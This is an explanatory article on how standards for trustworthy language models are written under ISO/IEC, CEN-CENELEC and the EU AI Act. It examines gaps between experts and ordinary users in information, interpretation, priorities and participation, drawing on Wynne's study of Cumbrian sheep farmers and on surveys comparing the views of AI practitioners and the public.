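# Experts, Ordinary Users and the Standards for Trustworthy Language Models

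## What is a standard for trustworthy AI, and who writes it?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these products for medical explanations, legal drafts and help with homework, usually without being able to check how the model reached its answer. Standards for trustworthy AI set out when such reliance is justified. Small groups of specialists write most of these standards, which affect a far larger public, few of whom have ever read any standard. Researchers have begun to study this mismatch. It is also a political dispute in the European Union, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves much of its technical detail to standards that private organisations write.

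Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, observed that people who discuss AI standards often mean different things by "standard." Three meanings matter for language models.

### Principles, technical standards and company rules

In its loosest sense, a standard is a principle, such as privacy, fairness or accountability. Nobody can test a model for fairness until someone decides what would count as unfair. Benk and colleagues, whose 2025 study of users' expectations is central to this subject, mostly use "standard" in this sense and speak of high-level standards.

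A technical standard is much more definite. It is a published document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out requirements or methods for a product or process. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. Their European counterparts include CEN and CENELEC, which work closely together. Fort sorts technical standards by purpose: terminology, how an organisation should manage a process, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in which national delegations have equal votes. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Companies follow such standards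 voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to, and most readers have to pay to see them.

AI companies also write rules for how their own models behave, such as which requests to refuse. *Standardizing Intelligence* (Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) describes one way these rules take effect. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" method, the company trains a model to reason over the company's safety specifications when a prompt looks harmful, and to pick out the passages that apply. No outside body has to agree to these specifications. The paper defines standards broadly enough to include frameworks, guidelines and checklists, so a company's rulebook could count as a standard under that definition, though not under the narrower usage. The paper also calls standards "expert-defined" because proposing measurable requirements normally takes substantial knowledge of a field.

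Fairness can take very different forms as a principle, a technical standard and a company rule. The principle is that a model should treat people fairly. A technical standard might look like the document on "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias" that a European committee is drafting, from which a developer would learn what to measure and what to do about the result. A company rule might specify how the model should respond when an employer asks it to rank job applicants whose names hint at their ethnicity. A legislator could endorse the principle without having any view on how to measure bias, and users could still find a chatbot's answers unfair even if its engineers had satisfied the measure.

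### What ISO and IEC mean by trustworthiness

ISO and IEC published a technical report on trustworthiness in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020, which defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The report imposes no requirements, but its definition matters because it sets two conditions. A system must meet stakeholders' expectations, and it must be possible to verify that it does.

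Trustworthiness requires, among other things, that stakeholders have expectations and that the system meets them, so it depends partly on people. An engineer can measure how often a model gives a wrong dosage for a medicine, but can't learn from the model alone what error rate patients expect, or whether they mind errors less when an answer is marked as uncertain. ISO and IEC's AI vocabulary defines a stakeholder broadly, as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. This includes lay users, who work with language models daily without needing to know how they are built, and a job applicant whose letter a model sorts, even if that applicant has never used a chatbot.

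The other condition is verifiability, meaning that somebody can check whether the system meets the expectation. This pushes standard-writers towards whatever they can measure or document. A user may expect a chatbot to "be straight with me". To make that verifiable, someone has to translate it into, say, a rate of false statements or a duty to disclose uncertainty, and the translation may lose part of what the user meant.

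ISO and IEC's definition therefore makes users' expectations part of trustworthiness, so a committee without good evidence about them is missing one of its inputs. The definition gives no method for finding out what stakeholders expect and does not require a committee to ask anyone. It also gives no rule for cases where stakeholders disagree, such as when one user wants a chatbot to remember last month's conversation about an illness and another wants it forgotten. Experts may infer users' expectations from their own experience, and whether they do so correctly is an empirical question.

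### From proposal to publication

EN 18286:2026 is a convenient example because it has been through every stage of development. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities they use to ensure their products keep meeting requirements.

Work on a technical standard begins with a proposal. Fort explains that ISO and IEC committees respond to market need rather than setting their own agenda, and that members demonstrate this need by proposing and approving projects. In Europe, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also send the standards bodies a formal request. It did so for AI in 2023 and issued an amended version in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas that it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover, including quality management, risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.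 Before it makes a request, the Commission consults four EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers.

An international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, already existed and might have made a new one unnecessary. The European Commission assessed it and ruled it out because, as it later told the European Ombudsman, the standard and the AI Act differed fundamentally in their aims and their concept of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk very competently in ISO's sense and still leave the public exposed to harm, so choosing a technical definition can also mean choosing whose interests count.

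A working group of JTC 21 did the drafting. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee, in June 2021 to write AI standards. Experts join by applying through their country's national standards body. The four consulted organisations may also send representatives, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits one of them, the consumer body ANEC, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the text or vote.

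The general public cannot follow this stage. CEN and CENELEC's internal rules keep working documents inside the cooperating bodies, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation. As a result, people dispute who sits on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, shows that the dispute continues.

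A working group aims for consensus, which in standards work means general agreement with no sustained opposition on a substantial point. Consensus need not be unanimous, but the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025.

The draft then went to public enquiry, which was open until 22 January 2026. At this stage, any interested party may comment through the national standards bodies. In Germany, for example, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation* page directs companies to register with DIN, the national body, to read and comment on drafts. The enquiry is the main formal way for people outside the working groups to have a say, but taking part is demanding for a lay user, who would have to know that the draft exists,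 find the right portal and turn an everyday complaint into an amendment to a clause on quality management.

Only the 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC can vote. Organisations representing consumers, workers and other groups can issue a formal opinion, which ETUC, in a presentation from a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, described as nice to have but with "limited teeth". Members normally vote twice, first during an enquiry and then in a separate formal vote on the final text. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC, worried about delays, decided that JTC 21's key standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. Some of the committee's experts objected. EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote anyway, since a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the closing date of a formal approval vote. CEN and CENELEC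 adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, and then put it on sale.

### How a standard gains legal effect

A standard gains legal effect in the EU only through a further step after a standards body publishes it. That step applies only to harmonised standards, which are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI write at the Commission's request.

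Under an arrangement dating from 1985, EU product legislation states essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. When the standards body delivers a text, the Commission checks it against the law and its own request. Among other criteria, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests must be reproducible. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex shows how far the presumption extends by mapping the standard's clauses to those requirements. According to the Commission's FAQ, this presumption shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

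Providers don't have to use the standard. Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, a guide from a non-profit that follows the AI Act closely, points out that a company may interpret the law itself and comply by other means. It then loses the presumption of conformity and risks misreading a provision such as "appropriate" accuracy. Most company lawyers would probably prefer the standard, so a voluntary document can come to define, in practice, what the law requires.

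The Commission has limited control over the content of standards. It can decline to cite a standard in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation, in which case the Commission may keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical substance, because standardisation is "a private, independently operating activity". The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards to people who had asked for them. The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. In its view, the duty to disclose does not cover drafts, minutes or the names of participants, and begins when a standard is cited, after the choices in the text have been made.

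When the Commission gave the Ombudsman this account, in reply to an inquiry of September 2025, it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

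### Which of these documents cover language models

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard EN 18286 as a means of complying with Article 17 of the AI Act, which binds providers of high-risk AI systems. These are applications that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. EN 18286 is not a standard for language models, but it applies when a company builds one into a high-risk system, such as a tool that screens job applicants. Even then, it governs the provider's procedures for developing and maintaining the system and doesn't specify what the tool should say to a rejected applicant.

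*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Its recitals refer to delays in preparing standards. The Act will not take full effect until 2028.

Language models themselves fall under a different chapter of the Act, on "general-purpose AI models". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, names OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Harmonised standards could cover these too, because Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow a cited standard (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards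 for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to try out the existing code of practice before it pursues standards for general-purpose models.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest thing the EU has to a standard for language models. The Commission has endorsed it as a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's obligations, but following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. The code largely covers how a company organises itself. Commitment 8, for instance, covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider that signs up must decide who oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is sound. The provider must also give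 those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. A second code, on transparent AI systems, is meant to help companies meet duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

International standards work that bears directly on language models was mostly still in draft when ETUC's newsletter surveyed it in November 2025. SC 42 had projects on the risks of generative AI, the quality of its output, and how to assess systems that take a text prompt and return text. It was also working with JTC 21 on methods for evaluating the accuracy of natural language processing. These projects are closer to what a user sees on the screen than anything in EN 18286, but accuracy and output quality are only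 part of what a user might expect. For most of the rest, including what a chatbot refuses, how it handles contested questions and how frankly it admits to not knowing, the rules in force are largely those the company has written for its own model.

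## What exactly is the gap between experts and users?

*Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Benk, Wettstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a "vast knowledge gap" between the experts who shape standards for language models and the users whose values are at stake. The phrase refers to two problems: users may lack the information or background to tell whether a model meets a standard, and experts may misjudge how users understand the standard's words. People who speak of a gap often also mean that experts and users care about different things, and that users have no part in deciding the standards.

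These are four separate problems: an information gap, an interpretation gap, a priority gap and a participation gap. Solving one can leave the others unchanged.

### Fairness in a chatbot

When Benk and colleagues interviewed users, they collected six criteria for fairness alone, including equal access, a plurality of opinions and "equal output", meaning that answers are as good for one user as for another. Suppose a committee writing a fairness standard for chatbots chooses equal output. An engineer could test it by asking the chatbot the same questions in fluent English and in the English of people still learning the language, then comparing the quality of the answers.

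Even if users defined fairness exactly as the committee does, ranked it as highly and helped design the test, someone who writes to the chatbot in her second language still couldn't tell whether it passes. She sees only her own conversations, and a poor answer might be due to her phrasing, a hard question or chance. She could learn what the committee measures from a plain-language guide, but to close the information gap she also needs someone who can compare thousands of conversations and whom she has reason to believe.

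An interpretation gap can persist even when a company is completely open. Suppose users demand a fairness rule in a public vote, experts draft it, and the company publishes every test result in terms anyone can follow. The voters wanted balanced answers to political questions, but the drafters took fairness to mean equal output. The chatbot passes the tests, users still call it unfair, and the experts can't see why. To prevent this, the experts would have to ask users which answers seem unfair, preferably by showing them real ones, before finishing the draft.

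A priority gap appears when fairness conflicts with another value, such as privacy. To measure equal output, the company may need to know which users are learners, or what their first language is, and some users would rather not say. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked survey participants about conflicts between values, including fairness and privacy. They found that AI practitioners prioritised fairness more often than a representative sample of Americans, who emphasised safety, privacy and performance. So experts and users might agree on what fairness means, read the same test results and hold equal votes, and still disagree about collecting the data. Neither side has made a mistake that more information could correct. They can look for a test that needs less data, compromise or outvote one another.

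Finally, a participation gap can remain even if the committee guesses right about everything. Its members, all engineers, might choose the test users would have chosen, publish the results clearly and give privacy the weight users would have given it. Users would then have no complaint about the content of the standard, but they would have no way to object if the next edition were worse. One person interviewed by Benk and colleagues said, "I have no control anyway." Only a right of some kind, whether a vote, a seat on the committee or an appeal, closes this gap. How much the gap matters when the content is already good depends on whether one values having a say for its own sake or only because it tends to produce better decisions.

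### The charge that principles are "empty vessels"

In these examples the experts at least knew what they meant by fairness. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, argue that the field of AI ethics has no agreed content at all. They call it an "empty vessel" that anyone, including technology companies, can fill with whatever they prefer. They especially criticize the voluntary codes that companies write for themselves with hardly any provision for enforcement. Benk and colleagues apply the same criticism to single concepts such as fairness and safety.

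If they are right, part of the interpretation gap lies among the experts. Two engineers on the same committee can both vote for fairness and then build different things. Jakesch and colleagues cite critics who suspect that people agree on high-level principles because vague wording hides their rival interpretations. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, describes the same difficulty with trustworthiness, which nearly everyone seems to want from AI, although what it entails is much less clear.

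The remedy depends on who should supply the content. Benk and colleagues ask users, while Yeung and colleagues turn to international human rights law because courts have ruled many times on what its equally broad words require. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as protecting other people's reputations. A restriction must go no further than its purpose requires. Most ethics codes have no comparable procedure for resolving a clash between two principles, such as fairness and privacy in the chatbot test.

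Human rights law is probably less useful for the details. A right against discrimination does not settle how much worse a model's answers to a learner can be before the difference counts as unfair. Yeung and colleagues themselves expect human rights standards to meet many, but not all, of the concerns now discussed as AI ethics.

### How people judge a system they cannot inspect

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) present the trustworthiness assessment model, a theory of how someone like the second-language user reaches a judgement. Benk and colleagues took the term "individual standards" from an earlier version of the model.

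In this theory, a person's individual standards are the requirements a system must meet to be trustworthy for them. The system's characteristics, such as its error rate on a given set of questions, do not depend on who is assessing it. Its *actual trustworthiness* is the degree to which those characteristics match the person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. The same system can therefore be trustworthy for one person but not for another, even if both require the same thing. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of two patients who each require an AI system to classify skin cancer with 90 per cent accuracy. A system that reaches 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin would meet that standard for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

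*Perceived trustworthiness* is the person's own attempt to fill in the list, marking each item with a tick or a cross, or leaving it blank if they are unsure. Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people rely on cues such as a published accuracy figure, a company logo or a colleague's remark. They can judge accurately only if relevant cues are available and they notice and interpret them correctly. For the second-language user, test results broken down by fluency would be highly relevant, but the company might not publish them, or might put them behind a link she never sees. She might also find only an average for all users and assume it applies to her.

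Schlicker and colleagues distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones. A person may sensibly use every cue she has and still be wrong because the cue that mattered was missing. Blaming her would be unfair, and training her to read cues better would not solve the problem.

Many cues come from other people who have already judged the system, such as its designers, a certification body or a friend. These "secondary cues" save effort, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, Alice thinks a fair system treats everyone equally, while Bob thinks it should give more to those who contribute more. Both say they want fairness, and neither notices the disagreement. If Bob relies on Alice's endorsement, he may trust a system that fails his own test. They therefore advise standards committees and certifiers to make sure people can find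 out whether a system reflects their own standards. This advice applies to any label that simply reads "trustworthy AI".

The theory is conceptual and comes with no data of its own. Schlicker and colleagues concede that people may be unable to state their individual standards or to say which cues they used. If trustworthiness is a match with expectations, a system also becomes more trustworthy when people expect less of it. Schlicker and colleagues accept this and think it useful where expectations are unrealistic, but a company could get the same result by teaching its users to expect little. ISO and IEC's definition has the same weakness because it also rests on expectations. And a committee could follow all the advice about cues, so that everyone judged the chatbot accurately, without letting anyone outside the committee influence what the chatbot does.

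### Why public trust may depend on institutions

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, question whether ordinary people should have to make such assessments. Much research on trust in AI borrows from studies of organisations, where one person decides whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and principled, and then whether to risk relying on them. Knowles and Richards find that the public cannot properly complete any of these steps. People have neither the expertise nor the time to check every AI system they meet, and often don't know that they have met one. They have to consider AI's effects on society as well as their own risk. They are also subject to AI and hardly users of it, and they mostly cannot refuse it, so their distrust puts no commercial pressure on developers.

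For Knowles and Richards, the object of people's trust is the system of rules and enforcement around AI, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they argue that such an institution needs recognisable signs of what counts as trustworthy, norms backed by visible sanctions, and people with the power to enforce them. They propose documentation written for outside auditors and a body of precedents, similar to case law, on which systems were acceptable and why. Representatives of the institution earn trust through "facework", which is conduct that shows its rules and powers in use. A regulator does facework when it announces that it has found a harmful system and taken it out of use.

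Knowles and Richards also argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, because an explanation may imply that each person ought to understand and check the system, when that job belongs to the institution. They derive this from their theory and did not test it. They still want the public to have a role, and they expect lawsuits to help establish what is acceptable. They also insist that auditors must be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions.

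Some of Knowles and Richards's argument fits chatbots less well than the AI systems they were writing about in 2021. People knowingly open a chatbot and can switch to a rival, so they have more choice than Knowles and Richards allowed. But no user can compare thousands of other people's conversations, so the conclusion still holds for the fairness test, and the second-language user needs a competent inspector more than a lesson in how neural networks work.

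An inspector closes the information gap for the user, but she then depends on the inspector to check the right thing. Knowles and Richards recognize this and want the institution to define trustworthiness in terms that relate to public concerns. They give no method for discovering those concerns, and suggest that leaders in the AI community might draw up the first example cases. The other three gaps could easily remain under this arrangement. Knowles and Richards also say that the regulatory system must function *visibly*, which is hard to reconcile with JTC 21's closed drafting.

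### The objection from science studies

Some social scientists are wary of the phrase "knowledge gap". Researchers in science studies, who examine science as a social activity, have long criticised the deficit model, which assumes that people resist expert advice because they know too little, so experts need only explain themselves better. Benk and colleagues are open to this criticism when they recommend "strategic communication measures", although they also call for transparent governance.

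The best-known case against the deficit model is Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), based on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, supposedly for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. Wynne counts over four thousand restricted farms across Britain. A later account, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, puts the number at about 9,000, with more than four million sheep.

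The scientists had expected contamination to fall quickly because their model was based on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept taking it up and lambs kept eating the plants.

The farmers knew about sheep, even though they could not have corrected the scientists' soil chemistry. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination, farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have very little of it. One official mentioned straw as feed, and a farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

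Many farmers also suspected, mostly in private, that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. When Wynne and his fellow interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the scientists, many began talking about the secrecy after that fire. The interviewers did not at first recognise this as an answer, but the farmers were judging the scientists' claim by the record of the institutions behind it.

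Wynne argues that people judge scientists on rational grounds. They ask whether predictions come true, whether scientists listen to others and admit mistakes, which institutions the scientists are affiliated with, and how those institutions have behaved before. A chatbot user can reason in the same way. One of Benk and colleagues' interviewees said that when a company promises to delete your data, "no one can guarantee that". This is a fair assessment of what a user can verify, and a course on language models would not enable them to verify more.

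The case also suggests that questionnaires can mismeasure the gap. Farmers kept their doubts to themselves partly because relatives and neighbours worked at Sellafield, and Wynne thinks an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

Cumbria is one of many such cases. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* reports that local knowledge has repeatedly proved more sensitive to local conditions than expert accounts. The paper also notes that conflicts between local people and experts have become a popular research subject, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often local people are right.

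### Who counts as an expert?

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examine the sheep farmers and draw a narrower lesson. They agree that certified scientists have no monopoly on relevant knowledge. Decisions by experts alone provoke popular opposition, which they call the Problem of Legitimacy. But they worry that if the farmers' case shows that "the public" should take part in technical decisions, there would be no obvious limit on how many people should, and the process could stall. They call this the Problem of Extension.

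Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction. They regard people like the farmers as experts without certificates and call them "experience-based experts". They stress that these experts belong to small specialist groups and are not spread throughout the population. They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with its practitioners.

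On this view most chatbot users are not experts on chatbots, however many hours they spend with them, because the term covers only specialist abilities. A teacher who has spent years with learners of English does have specialist knowledge. She could tell the fairness committee which of the learners' typical mistakes to include in its test questions, much as the farmers could tell scientists what happens to fenced sheep. The committee would learn something by inviting her, but it still would not have heard from users in general. Collins and Evans separate expertise from political rights, so other users would have to base their claim to be heard on their stake in the outcome.

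Every user knows what they expect from a language model, and the committee does not. Having expectations takes no special skill, so it does not make anyone an expert in Collins and Evans' sense. But a committee that works to ISO and IEC's definition still has to learn those expectations from users, some of whom will struggle to put them into words.

### A gap that runs both ways

Benk and colleagues can answer the charge that they repeat the deficit model, because they attribute part of the ignorance to the experts. The sheep case supports them, since the scientists did not know about valley grass and fenced sheep and did not ask.

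The farmers lacked knowledge too, and tried to get it. They asked the agriculture ministry for caesium readings taken on the high hills before Chernobyl, to test its claim that there had been no significant contamination. The ministry referred them first to a document containing only later data, and then to earlier readings from the lowland coast. The information gap was real, and the farmers had good reason to want it closed. Wright and Nerlich, in *Use of the deficit model in a shared culture of argumentation*, found that some people with no specialist knowledge of foot and mouth disease, a livestock infection, themselves argued that scientists should communicate better with the public. The objection to the deficit model is a good reason not to assume that doubters are ignorant, but not to withhold information that people have asked for.

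The ministry and the farmers each lacked knowledge the other had, but they also differed in their power to decide. Even if the ministry had understood hill farming perfectly and the farmers had understood how caesium behaves, someone would still have had to decide how much loss to farmers was justified by a given risk to people who eat lamb, and the ministry would have made that decision.

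## How far do experts and the public differ?

The priority gap is the easiest of the four gaps to measure with a questionnaire. Since 2022, several teams have asked specialists and ordinary people the same questions about AI and compared the answers. They found some very large differences, mostly in what people expect AI to do. Differences in what people want from AI tend to be smaller, and a few are close to zero.

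### Twelve values, three groups of people

Jakesch and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of values among these studies. They surveyed 743 people selected to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI systems) and 175 AI practitioners. They took most of their values from published ethics guidelines and added performance, which AI researchers often use to compare systems. Participants in pilot studies did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence" well, so the team used "safety" and "social good" instead. The other nine values were privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency, autonomy, inclusiveness, dignity, solidarity and sustainability. Each of the twelve came with a short explanation in everyday language.

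Respondents did three tasks. They picked the five values they thought most important for AI in general. They then rated how important particular values were in a described setting, such as a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants will repay a loan, or a streaming service recommending films. Finally, they read about developers who could not satisfy two values at once and said which value should come first. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516 people in the representative sample, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

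In the first task, 76 per cent of the representative sample chose safety, and more than 60 per cent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did.

When rating values, however, practitioners scored most of them lower than the public did, including fairness. Jakesch and colleagues estimated the differences with a regression that held the setting and respondents' backgrounds constant. On a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1, with a baseline of about 0.8 for most values, practitioners' ratings were lower by 0.10 for accountability, 0.09 for transparency, 0.08 for privacy and 0.06 for safety and fairness. The difference for performance was not statistically significant, and for autonomy there was practically none. Picking five values forces people to leave seven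 out, while a rating scale lets them call everything important. The results therefore support the claim that practitioners care more about fairness than the public does only when people pick values, not when they rate them.

These effects are also small. The rating for fairness was 0.18 lower for the streaming service than for the bank, a difference about three times the effect of being a practitioner. All the variables together, including setting, group, gender, ethnicity, age and politics, explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in ratings, so knowing that someone builds AI for a living is of very little help in predicting how they will rate a particular value.

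The groups mostly agreed on which values to prioritise when they conflicted. Majorities put privacy ahead of performance and fairness, and all three samples put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. If these answers carry over to chatbots, most practitioners and most of the public would hesitate to collect data on users' first languages to test whether a chatbot treats learners of English fairly. The representative sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Practitioners leaned further towards fairness, but the difference was not statistically significant in the regression.

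Politics mattered more. Liberal respondents were 15.5 per cent more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance, and 52 per cent of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the representative sample. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that politics explains about 27 per cent of the difference in how practitioners evaluated fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most values higher than others did, and the shortage of both among practitioners explains about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. So part of the apparent effect of expertise comes from who becomes a practitioner.

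The survey would be limited even with a larger sample, because respondents could choose only among values that the researchers had taken from experts' guidelines and the research literature. The researchers also did not examine whether the groups understood these values in the same way. When the AI company Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears in late 2025, 56 per cent feared "cognitive dependency", the second most common fear after job loss. None of the twelve values clearly covers this fear, though autonomy might if interpreted broadly.

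### Forecasts and values

Two people can disagree about AI because they want different things or because they expect different things. Suppose two committee members care equally about learners of English. One thinks a fairness test would waste money because she expects the next generation of chatbots to understand learners perfectly. The other wants the test because he expects chatbots to keep misunderstanding them. Better evidence could settle this disagreement, but it could not settle a disagreement about how much privacy to give up for the test.

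*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the polling organisation Pew, covers both expectations and wishes. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. The experts had written papers or given presentations for at least one of 21 AI conferences. Pew had no reliable profile of all AI experts, so it could not weight their answers in the same way, and the expert figures describe only those who replied.

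| Share who say that… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| they are highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| they are highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
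| they are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| they are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| they want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| they worry more about too little government regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| they have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differed most on whether AI will turn out well for the country and for themselves. On control, regulation and trust in companies, they were within about five percentage points of each other. Experts were not more optimistic on every question. For example, 62 per cent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

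Concern is harder to classify. A person can be very worried about job loss because they think it is likely or because they would mind it a great deal. The public expected more job loss than the experts did and worried about it more, so different forecasts could explain much of the difference in worry. The gap in concern about human connection could have either cause. The two groups have similar levels of concern about bias, so it is hard to argue that experts neglect something the public cares deeply about there, although the groups may have different kinds of bias in mind.

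A third of the public were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, and 26 per cent did not know how much control over it they wanted, compared with 4 per cent of experts. Wynne's study of sheep farmers is a reason not to read such answers as indifference. Only a third of US adults had ever tried a chatbot at the time, compared with 98 per cent of the experts, so the survey is better evidence about people whom AI affects than about people who use language models daily.

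US public opinion has barely changed since 2024. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2024 the figures were 51 and 11 per cent.

The sharpest difference in forecasts is in Anthropic's survey of the public and its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91 per cent of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but 5 per cent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. A Korean-language summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and says that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do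 today.

Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. This suggests that staff and the public reason similarly about AI's effect on jobs but start from different beliefs about how capable it will become. Experience may explain part of the difference in beliefs. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 per cent of other US adults.

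Anthropic's staff are unusual experts, since many presumably joined because they expected AI to matter enormously. These findings are also about forecasts, and do not show whether staff and the public would find the same level of unemployment acceptable. But different forecasts can affect a standard. A committee that expects very capable systems by 2030 may write rules for dangers that most of the public does not foresee, or treat a fault that annoys users now as temporary.

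### A disagreement about consent

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train AI models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Thirty-one per cent of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4 per cent of the public.

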